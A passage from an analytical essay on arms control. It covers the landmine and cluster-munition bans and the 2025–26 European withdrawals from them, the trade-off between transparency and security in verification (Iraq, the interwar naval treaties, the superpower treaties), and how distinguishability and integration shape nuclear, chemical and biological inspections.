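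Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are harder to explain by usefulness. Mines slow attackers and steer them towards the defenders' guns, so a small force can hold a wide front. A single cluster munition scatters bomblets over an area that would otherwise take dozens of ordinary shells to cover, and it can hit moving vehicles. Both weapons also kill civilians long after the fighting ends. Estimates of the share of bomblets that fail to explode range from 5 to 30 per cent, and children pick up the unexploded ones.

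The two bans followed much the same steps.

| Step | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| CCW talks fall short of a ban | 1995–96 | November 2006 |
| One government starts separate talks | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, November 2006 |
| States endorse the goal in advance | Brussels, June 1997: 97 states | Oslo, February 2007: 46 states |
| States negotiate the treaty | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
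| States sign | Ottawa, December 1997: 122 states | Oslo, December 2008: 94 states |

In each case a core group of small and medium-sized states planned the meetings and prepared the text. For the mine ban, the group included Canada, Austria, Norway and South Africa. The goal was fixed before the treaty talks began, so a government that wanted only milder restrictions could not reopen the question of whether to have a ban. The organisers also set a deadline. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Delegates had about fourteen months, and any government that stalled risked public blame for a missed date.

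Delegates sought consensus, but the rules of procedure let them adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, so no single state had a veto. At the 1997 talks, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The conference refused these requests, and the United States did not sign the treaty. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have held out until others gave way.

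The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations formed in 1992, attended the negotiations and could speak at them. Its members included people who cleared mines and people injured by them. Campaigners supplied governments with evidence and told the press which delegations were weakening the text. The Nautilus Institute's *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* also credits their use of new communications technology. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) stresses how quickly the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China.

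Humanitarian bans suit weapons that do most of their harm in the places where armies use them. A country that stops laying mines protects its own farmers even if its neighbours keep laying them, so a ban is useful before every major power joins. A treaty on gas or nuclear weapons does much less for a member whose rival has not joined.

Military usefulness still influenced both treaties. The Ottawa Convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The Oslo Convention exempts some munitions with a few bomblets that seek individual targets and disable themselves, and it lets members fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions. Many states with tense borders, including India, Pakistan, Iran and both Koreas, joined neither treaty.

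But some members gave up weapons their armed forces wanted. Britain went to the Dublin conference hoping to keep two types of cluster munition, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both before it ended. Finland stayed out of the mine ban until 2012 because its army relied on mines to defend a long border with Russia. It then joined and destroyed about a million mines. A government that cared only about military usefulness would have had little reason to do this.

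### Weapons that campaigners leave alone

No comparable campaign has formed against most weapons. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter explains this by the influence of a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, which act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and journalists tend to follow their lead, so a cause that the gatekeepers turn down usually stays marginal, however serious the harm.

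In Carpenter's account, the gatekeepers consider the suffering a weapon causes, but also whether the issue fits their mandate and existing campaigns, who else supports it, and whether they can win. A small group of academics was warning about autonomous weapons by 2009, but a broad campaign formed only after Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2012. Activists against depleted uranium, a dense metal used in some anti-tank shells, have never won comparable backing. Scientific doubt about its health effects may also explain this, and may have made the gatekeepers' caution sensible.

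Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, finds that an existing campaign needs money, strategic partners, uncertainty among policymakers and a chance to present the issue in a new way if it is to succeed. Policymakers have little uncertainty about a weapon that is central to their country's defence plans.

If campaigners choose causes they can win, the record of bans makes stigma look more powerful than it is, because their successes come mostly from weapons that armies valued somewhat but could manage without. Nobody has run a large campaign to stigmatize tanks, so the absence of a stigma against them is weak evidence that one is impossible.

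### What the bans changed

Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which cites the campaigners' Landmine Monitor. That is still less than half of the 15,000 a year that Sislin gave for mines alone in the 1990s. The ban probably helped reduce the toll, but clearance and the end of several wars also reduced it, and the early estimates were rough, so these figures cannot show how much the ban contributed.

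American policy is the best evidence that stigma can affect a state that has not joined a treaty. In 2014 the United States said it would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines, and limited their use to Korea. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower attributes this to campaigners and American politicians who kept pointing out the gap between what officials said about protecting civilians and what their policy allowed. Each administration moved a little closer to the ban to reduce the criticism.

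These changes were easy to reverse. The Trump administration dropped the limits in 2020 and the Biden administration restored them in 2022. In 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had been receiving American cluster munitions since 2023. Russia, also outside both treaties, has used both weapons heavily there. Stigma influenced the American government, which faced domestic critics, but the government still set it aside to help a partner under attack.

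### The European withdrawals of 2025–26

Lithuania left the Oslo Convention on cluster munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, according to the Russian news outlet RBC. All five border Russia, and their governments gave similar reasons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had to strengthen its defences because it shares a long border with a state outside the convention and had seen how Russia wages war. He promised that Finland would not use the mines in peacetime.

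Finland now plans to buy one million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Zaghloul's *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026). It destroyed roughly the same number after joining the Ottawa Convention. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Lithuania also plans to buy and produce mines.

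The convention's withdrawal rules give threatened states a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over, so it has to give notice at least six months before a war begins. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. Its foreign ministry argued that the ban restricts Ukraine's right to self-defence and that Ukraine had joined before Russia's aggression (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*). Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

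The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem that a ban lasts only while the weapon looks unnecessary. Suppose a government rates the military value of mines at 3 in quiet years and 8 when it fears invasion, and the harm from disgrace at 5. It gives up mines in quiet years, although they are useful to its army, and takes them back when the threat grows. A government that rates the harm from disgrace at 10 stays in the treaty throughout. If usefulness alone mattered, neither government would have given up mines in the first place.

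Finland's history resembles the first government's. Its withdrawal suggests that, for a state that fears Russia, the value of mines outweighed the stigma against them, though the stigma may have had some force. Even so, the usefulness explanation was better than the stigma explanation at predicting which members would leave.

Critics of the withdrawals reply that governments wrote these rules for war. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that governments undermine the laws of war when they follow such treaties in peacetime but drop them in wartime or over new security concerns. He also said the long-term danger to civilians far outweighs any military benefit. Overton (2026) makes a similar objection for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*. A 1996 ICRC study had already questioned whether the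 benefits of anti-personnel mines outweighed the drawbacks for the armies that laid them.

Türk is right about the purpose of the rules, but the convention allows members to leave in peacetime. His claim about military benefit is harder to assess. Defenders who mark and record their minefields pose less danger to civilians than the armies and rebels whose mines prompted the ban, though an invasion could leave defenders little time to keep careful records.

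Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the Ottawa Convention. Its border is only about 200 kilometres long, against more than 1,300 for Finland's, so mines would do less for its defence. But Norway also hosted the talks that produced the mine ban, and it started the talks on cluster munitions, so leaving would embarrass it more than most countries.

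## The trade-off between transparency and security

The Ottawa Convention has no inspectors, and a member that secretly kept some anti-personnel mines would gain little from them in a war. Governments are less willing to trust each other about weapons that could decide a war. If a rival might secretly build bombers or nuclear warheads, a government that kept its promise not to build them could end up worse off than in an arms race.

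Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their major weapons. Arming cost about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016, and two rivals would both gain if they could settle their disputes on the same terms without paying for the weapons. If the only obstacle were that one of them might cheat, that state could admit the other's inspectors, who would catch any cheating.

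States often refuse inspectors because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check. Someone who visits an air base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is guarded and where it keeps its fuel, which would help anyone planning to attack it. A deal must therefore meet two requirements at once:

- **Transparency:** monitoring must reveal enough to make secret arming a bad bet.
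- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the state doing it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

Sometimes no level of access provides enough transparency to verify compliance without revealing too much for a state's security. Two states can then fail to agree even though both want a deal and neither plans to cheat.

### When a deal works without inspectors

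Coe and Vaynman set out the argument as a game between two states. The arming state can invest in weapons secretly. The monitor can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming too. Under a deal, the arming state holds back and the monitor offers it better terms on whatever they are disputing. If the monitor relies only on its own spies, satellites and other outside sources, a deal is possible when:

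δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that outside intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by having a deal.
- k is the cost of one period's arming.
- W − V is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it.

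The right side is the arming state's expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the reward it stands to lose. The state loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then knows about the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 1, k is 0.05 and W − V is 4. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.67, and the left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so the probability of detection, τ, must be at least about 68 per cent. If spies and satellites would catch a secret programme only half the time, a deal would require inspectors.

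An arms agreement needs less monitoring when a state has less to gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because they are large and look different from civilian ships.

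### What inspectors add and what they give away

Inspectors raise the chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspectors learned only whether the arming state was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that little arming can happen in one period, so the monitor has time to react. In the example, if W − V were 6, the right side would be 1.03, and the left side could not exceed 0.9 even with certain detection. No level of inspection would then be enough, because the weapons would too often be ready before anyone could respond.

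Inspectors do learn other things, so a deal with inspection must meet a version of the earlier condition, with the higher chance of detection, and also this one:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the monitor can expect from a conflict if it uses what its inspectors have learned. The right side is the total value the two states can share, which is 10 in the example. Suppose a conflict without inspection would leave the monitor with 6 and the arming state with 3, and destroy the remaining 1. New weapons would raise the arming state's share to 7. The condition then requires A to be at most 6.26.

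The arming state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 3.74 to it. A deal has to offer it at least that much, which leaves at most 6.26 for the monitor. If the inspectors' information makes an attack worth more than 6.26 to the monitor, the monitor will do better by attacking. The arming state can foresee this, so it will not let the inspectors in.

The next table gives three invented levels of access. Whatever the monitor gains in a conflict from the inspectors' information, the arming state loses.

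| Access | Chance of detection (%) | Chance needed (%) | Value of conflict to the monitor | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 68 | 6.0 | No, too little detection |
| Visits to listed factories | 75 | 71 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Visits anywhere | 95 | 93 | 7.0 | No, above the limit of 6.26 |

The more access inspectors have, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Access strengthens the monitoring state, which must then get more from the deal, leaving less to reward the arming state for complying. Visits to any site detect almost all cheating, but they also make an attack too attractive to the monitoring state. If visits to listed factories caught only 60 per cent of cheating, none of the three levels of access would work.

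### Iraq after 1991

Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up weapons of mass destruction and missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The UN special commission, UNSCOM, and the IAEA shared the inspections. Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, and the resolution linked the lifting of sanctions to its compliance, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

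Outside intelligence was not enough. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. To be sure that nothing remained, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces where Saddam lived and to the security organisation that both protected him and concealed the weapons programmes.

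Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's safety. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In fact, Iraq had no WMD and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

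*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on captured Iraqi recordings, finds instead that Iraq behaved as it did mainly because Saddam and his advisers came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and had not received even "a piece of bread" in exchange. Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it feared that new admissions would bring more punishment. The chapter accepts that inspections threatened Saddam's rule, but gives that threat more weight in explaining Iraq's behaviour later in the 1990s, especially after 1998.

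This explains the early years better than the trade-off does, because Iraq was then hiding evidence of past programmes as well as protecting its leader. The trade-off better explains which sites Iraq blocked later. In both accounts, Saddam could not trust the United States to leave a disarmed Iraq alone. But inspectors who kept his secrets would not have ended the sanctions, so Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that there would have been no war without the trade-off.

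UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors removed most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. But they could not convince the American government that nothing was left.

### Why naval limits succeeded between the wars

In Washington in 1922, the five main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits on Britain, the United States and Japan to smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspectors.

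Inspectors were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, and Italy and Japan did build some cruisers above the limit, but this mattered much less than a secret battleship would have. The tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

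The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription produced trained reserves who looked like ordinary civilians. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) later analysed such problems in terms of distinguishability and integration. Inspections could have helped, since British and French officials both thought Allied inspections in defeated Germany had been effective. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused them.

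In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little this promise was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

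The American fear fits the security requirement closely. The British fear fits it less well, because Britain feared losing an ally's confidence as well as being attacked by enemies. Naval talks had two other advantages: only five navies mattered, and battleships were so expensive that every treasury wanted fewer of them.

The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* finds little support for the alternative explanation that governments limited battleships because they were offensive weapons. Governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

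### The superpowers

In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures" by the United States. The Soviet Union made a similar point in a 1959 disarmament proposal. That year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they exposed nothing on its own territory. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

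Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted they could let Soviet inspectors into American factories. The Interim Agreement of 1972 relied on satellites instead. Chayes (2021) explains in *Arms Control and Verification* that this worked because nuclear systems were then large and fixed. The agreement covered launchers and not missiles because satellites could detect silos and submarines but could not count the missiles.

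The comparison between the proposed 1964 freeze and the 1972 agreement is less clear than Coe and Vaynman suggest. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so they were already in use at the first attempt, though they improved before the second. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. The decision to count launchers shows that satellites shaped the agreement, but the change in launcher numbers may have mattered as much to the Soviet Union's willingness to sign.

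The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence. It eliminated missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

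The final treaty included short-notice inspections and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory made two missiles with identical first stages, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's container, so inspectors could recognise an SS-20 without learning the technical details of the SS-25. This reduced how much inspections revealed while keeping the chance of detecting a banned missile high enough.

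Soviet leaders had also changed their view of the risk. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The Politburo's political members outvoted him. They came to think inspections would embarrass the generals more than weaken the country. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on who judges it.

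The same fear appeared when Russia suspended New START's inspections in 2023. President Vladimir Putin complained that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may also have wanted to pressure Washington, but his complaint matches the security requirement almost exactly.

### What the 40 per cent figure means

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since states might have built some of the weapons even with perfectly discreet inspectors. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off may be responsible for a substantial portion of failures to control arms. For the later Cold War, they study two pairs of negotiations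 in detail, which is too few to estimate a percentage.

### Domestic politics

Another explanation is that the main obstacles to arms control lie inside governments and legislatures, as Miller (1984) argued about the United States in *Politics over Promise*. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely and how dangerous cheating is. If inspection posed no security risk, a government could satisfy its hawks by demanding as much inspection as they wanted.

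This reply works for hawks who would accept a treaty they could verify, but some legislators oppose any limit. When the US Senate debated a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999, opponents disputed whether the United States could detect foreign tests. According to *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019), some of them privately wanted to remain free to test. New START restored inspections in Russia and set limits consistent with the previous Republican administration's plans, yet twice as many Republican senators voted against it as for it.

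To win Republican senators' votes for New START, the Obama administration promised large sums for modernising nuclear weapons. *Ratification Premium* finds a wider pattern in which doves partly offset a treaty's cuts by increasing arms it does not cover. More inspection would not have removed the need for such concessions.

### Belief in superiority

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes governments that seek military advantage. Such a government may also refuse limits because it expects to win an arms race. But Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it at less expense, by having its rival concede the expected outcome of the race in advance.

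However, a deal also requires the two states to agree about who would win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman assume that both know the value of every outcome. Suppose instead that the monitor is confident of getting 6 from an arms race and the arming state is confident of getting 5. These add up to 11, but there is only 10 to divide, so no division satisfies both, and inspectors cannot help. Such overconfidence can prevent a deal even when there is no trade-off between transparency and security.

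Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposed aims when they signed the INF Treaty. Opposed aims rule out a deal only if one side prefers an arms race to any terms the other could offer.

### How much verification is enough

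Gallagher shows that American officials have used different standards for verification. In the 1950s they demanded something close to "foolproof" evidence of compliance. In the 1960s academics such as Thomas Schelling argued for "adequate" verification, which would detect a militarily significant violation in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because its officials thought even minor cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage.

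These standards rested on beliefs about Soviet intentions and the purpose of nuclear weapons, which no inspection could settle. In the invented example, an official who believes the gain from cheating is 3.5 would accept a 56 per cent chance of detection, while one who believes it is 5 would demand 93 per cent. The two could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agreed completely about what satellites can see.

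Gallagher also finds that some of Reagan's officials demanded inspections because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. A government that doesn't want an agreement may therefore hide this by arguing over access. This weakens some of Coe and Vaynman's evidence from the Cold War. The trade-off was still real, because the United States withdrew its own most demanding proposal when Soviet leaders began to accept inspections.

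### Many states and arms exporters

Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, even in the appendix, which lets both arm and monitor each other. A limit that suits one pair of rivals may not suit their neighbours. For example, India could not easily accept a ceiling based on Pakistan's forces, because it also arms against China.

An international inspectorate can ease the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied and keeping everything else secret. But each member then has to trust the inspectorate to keep that member's secrets from every other government, which UNSCOM failed to do for Iraq.

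The trade-off alone cannot explain why no worldwide treaty limits tanks. The members of the CFE Treaty inspected one another's tanks for years, so inspection was workable in Europe. Governments elsewhere would still have to agree on how many tanks each country could have.

The model also has no arms exporters. Coe and Vaynman count the money that two rivals save on weapons as a benefit of a deal, but when the rivals buy abroad, part of that money is a supplier's income. The supplier may therefore oppose a limit that both of its customers would accept. It can also help a customer cheat faster than if the customer had to build its own factories. In the example, raising the chance that arming succeeds in one period from 20 to 22 per cent raises the detection needed from 68 to 77 per cent. Imports can also make cheating easier to detect, because the weapons have to cross a border and the supplier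 keeps records of its sales.

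## Dual-use technology: why nuclear and chemical sites are inspected and biological sites are not

Transparency conflicts with security more sharply for some weapons than for others. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, while an inspector at a satellite factory may learn how the host's armed forces navigate, communicate and find targets.

Vaynman and Volpe trace such differences to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. These properties matter because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual-use status alone does not explain the differences.

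### How to score a technology

| Property | Attribute | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical properties | Do military and civilian versions look different? | Warships have heavy guns and armour |
| Distinguishability | Development | Do they need different equipment and methods? | One plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs |
| Distinguishability | Doctrine and deployment | Do armed forces keep and use it in a recognisable way? | Missiles sit in buried silos, space rockets on open launch pads |
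| Distinguishability | Conversion speed | How soon could the civilian version become a weapon? | A state with separated plutonium is already close to a bomb |
| Integration | Pervasiveness | How many military tasks and industries use it? | Explosives go into shells, mines, quarrying and airbags |
| Integration | Marginal cost | Is another unit cheap, and do advances spill over into other products? | Commercial competition made small drones cheap |

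Vaynman and Volpe decide which attributes matter most for each technology, without using a formula to combine them, then score its distinguishability as high or low. They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. For example, armies use artillery for many tasks, but civilians use it for little except avalanche control.

When distinguishability is low, a state needs more monitoring to detect cheating, but if integration is also high, that monitoring reveals more sensitive information. Inspectors may learn about other weapons that use the same technology, or about anything else the host keeps at the site. Even a visit to a civilian factory can help a rival choose bombing targets for a war, or expose trade secrets to the rival's companies.

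This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two properties combine. Suppose states will sign a deal only if they have at least a 70 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Satellites and spies give them an 80 per cent chance if the weapon looks military, but only 40 per cent if it looks civilian. Inspectors would raise the 40 per cent to 90. The deal benefits the inspected state by 3 units, while the secrets it loses through inspection harm it by 1 unit if the technology is niche and 5 if it is highly integrated.

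The deal works without inspectors if the weapon looks military. The parties can still add them with little loss for a niche technology, but for an integrated one they have to leave them out or restrict what they see. If the weapon looks civilian, the deal needs inspectors. The host accepts them for a niche technology, because it loses less from inspection than it gains from the deal, but refuses them for an integrated one. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of a civilian-looking weapon and an integrated technology the "dead zone", and they expect AI to fall into it.

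### What happened to 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have armed themselves with since the Industrial Revolution. They checked their list against the text of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors and railways, because states seldom had a reason to limit these, and counting them as failures of arms control would have made the theory look better supported than it was.

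The list has 24 technologies. Five of them (biotechnology, drones, firearms, long-range rockets and spacecraft) changed enough to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Technologies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; spacecraft before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Indistinguishable and integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; spacecraft after 1970; biotechnology after 1953 | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no verification |
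| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | Nuclear; chemical; biotechnology before 1953; long-range rockets before 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Treaties with inspectors on nuclear and chemical weapons; a ban on using biological ones; failed talks on rockets; no clear evidence from the other two |
| Distinguishable and integrated | 16 | Most conventional arms, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery | Some limits in many cases, with restricted inspections or none |

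Agreements on the largest group, eight kinds of weapon, relied on national intelligence alone, as the interwar naval treaties did. When states did allow inspectors, they limited where the inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The peace treaty between Israel and Egypt confined inspection to certain zones.

According to the theory, arms control is moderately promising for this whole group, so the theory does not explain why there is no worldwide limit on the number of tanks either.

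### Satellites and the anti-satellite talks

Spacecraft moved from the easiest group to the hardest. The first satellites did a few scientific or surveillance jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell which. A 1966 report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult" to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit but did not provide for inspection of satellites.

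In the 1970s, military and civilian satellites began to use similar orbits, and crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, where spacecraft often had to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors started using them too.

The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they could not work out how to let Moscow verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. The administration said inspections might help but could expose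 secrets about American forces and civilian uses of space.

A worsening relationship cannot fully explain why the first talks failed. The talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles. In the late 1980s they agreed to detailed inspections for missiles, but still not for satellites.

The contrast with 1967 is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the weapons were different. Neither superpower had much need for bombs in orbit when missiles could reach the same targets, but an anti-satellite weapon could disable an enemy's surveillance satellites. From 1983 the Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have hindered. Some officials who cited verification may have opposed the agreement even if it could have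 been verified, as Gallagher found in other negotiations.

Long-range rockets became easier to control as missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. This change, along with better satellites and the growth of the Soviet arsenal, helps explain why the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed and the 1972 agreement succeeded.

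### Nuclear safeguards

A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make the explosive core of a bomb. The NPT lets its members run such plants but requires those without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. In 1967 a senior American official said that spies could often find a nuclear site, but that without inspection it was "usually impossible to determine" what went on inside.

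Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180, it should hold 520. If inspectors find only 512, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for one bomb. A 1 per cent measurement error would hide more than 5 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material.

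An audit of declared material cannot reveal an undeclared plant. After Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though states may decline it.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerate inspections of nuclear plants because the plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also thought inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

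Another reason nuclear inspections reveal few military secrets is that the NPT does not require inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states, which have the most to hide. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspection data could help an enemy target nuclear plants, so the risk to other states is not negligible. Israel and the United States bombed such plants in Iran in June 2025, and other governments with enemies may now worry more about this risk, whether or not inspection data helped the attackers.

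### Chemical inspections and the chemical industry

Chemical weapons are also hard to tell from civilian products. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids. Many factories switch between products, and thousands of sites worldwide could make something dangerous.

Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then turned to the civilian industry, where companies feared for their trade secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, governments persuaded the industry to accept inspections, and company experts helped write the procedures. Chemical firms were already used to inspections by their own governments. By the 1990s much of their technology was also old and widely known, so inspectors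 could learn little of value to a competitor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists. The first, which has the tightest limits, covers sarin and other warfare agents with almost no peaceful use. The second includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Member states must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and inspectors may visit a site once its annual output passes 200 tonnes.

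Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, because too many industries use it, but the treaty still bans its use as a weapon. The appendix mistakenly gives it as an example from the third list.

Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site they suspect, declared or not. The host may "manage access" by locking papers in a safe or covering sensitive equipment to protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this compromise would work in a serious dispute.

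### A biological ban without inspectors

The methods used for plutonium do not work for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample within days, which leaves no fixed quantity to account for. The same equipment can make medicines or weapons. An inspector who finds anthrax in a vaccine laboratory has found nothing illegal, because the BWC permits work on disease for peaceful and protective purposes.

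The BWC's negotiators deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would have rejected on-site inspection, and the United States did not press for it. Washington had already given up its own biological weapons as militarily unimportant, and it assumed that Moscow would see little point in cheating. Instead, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until after the Cold War.

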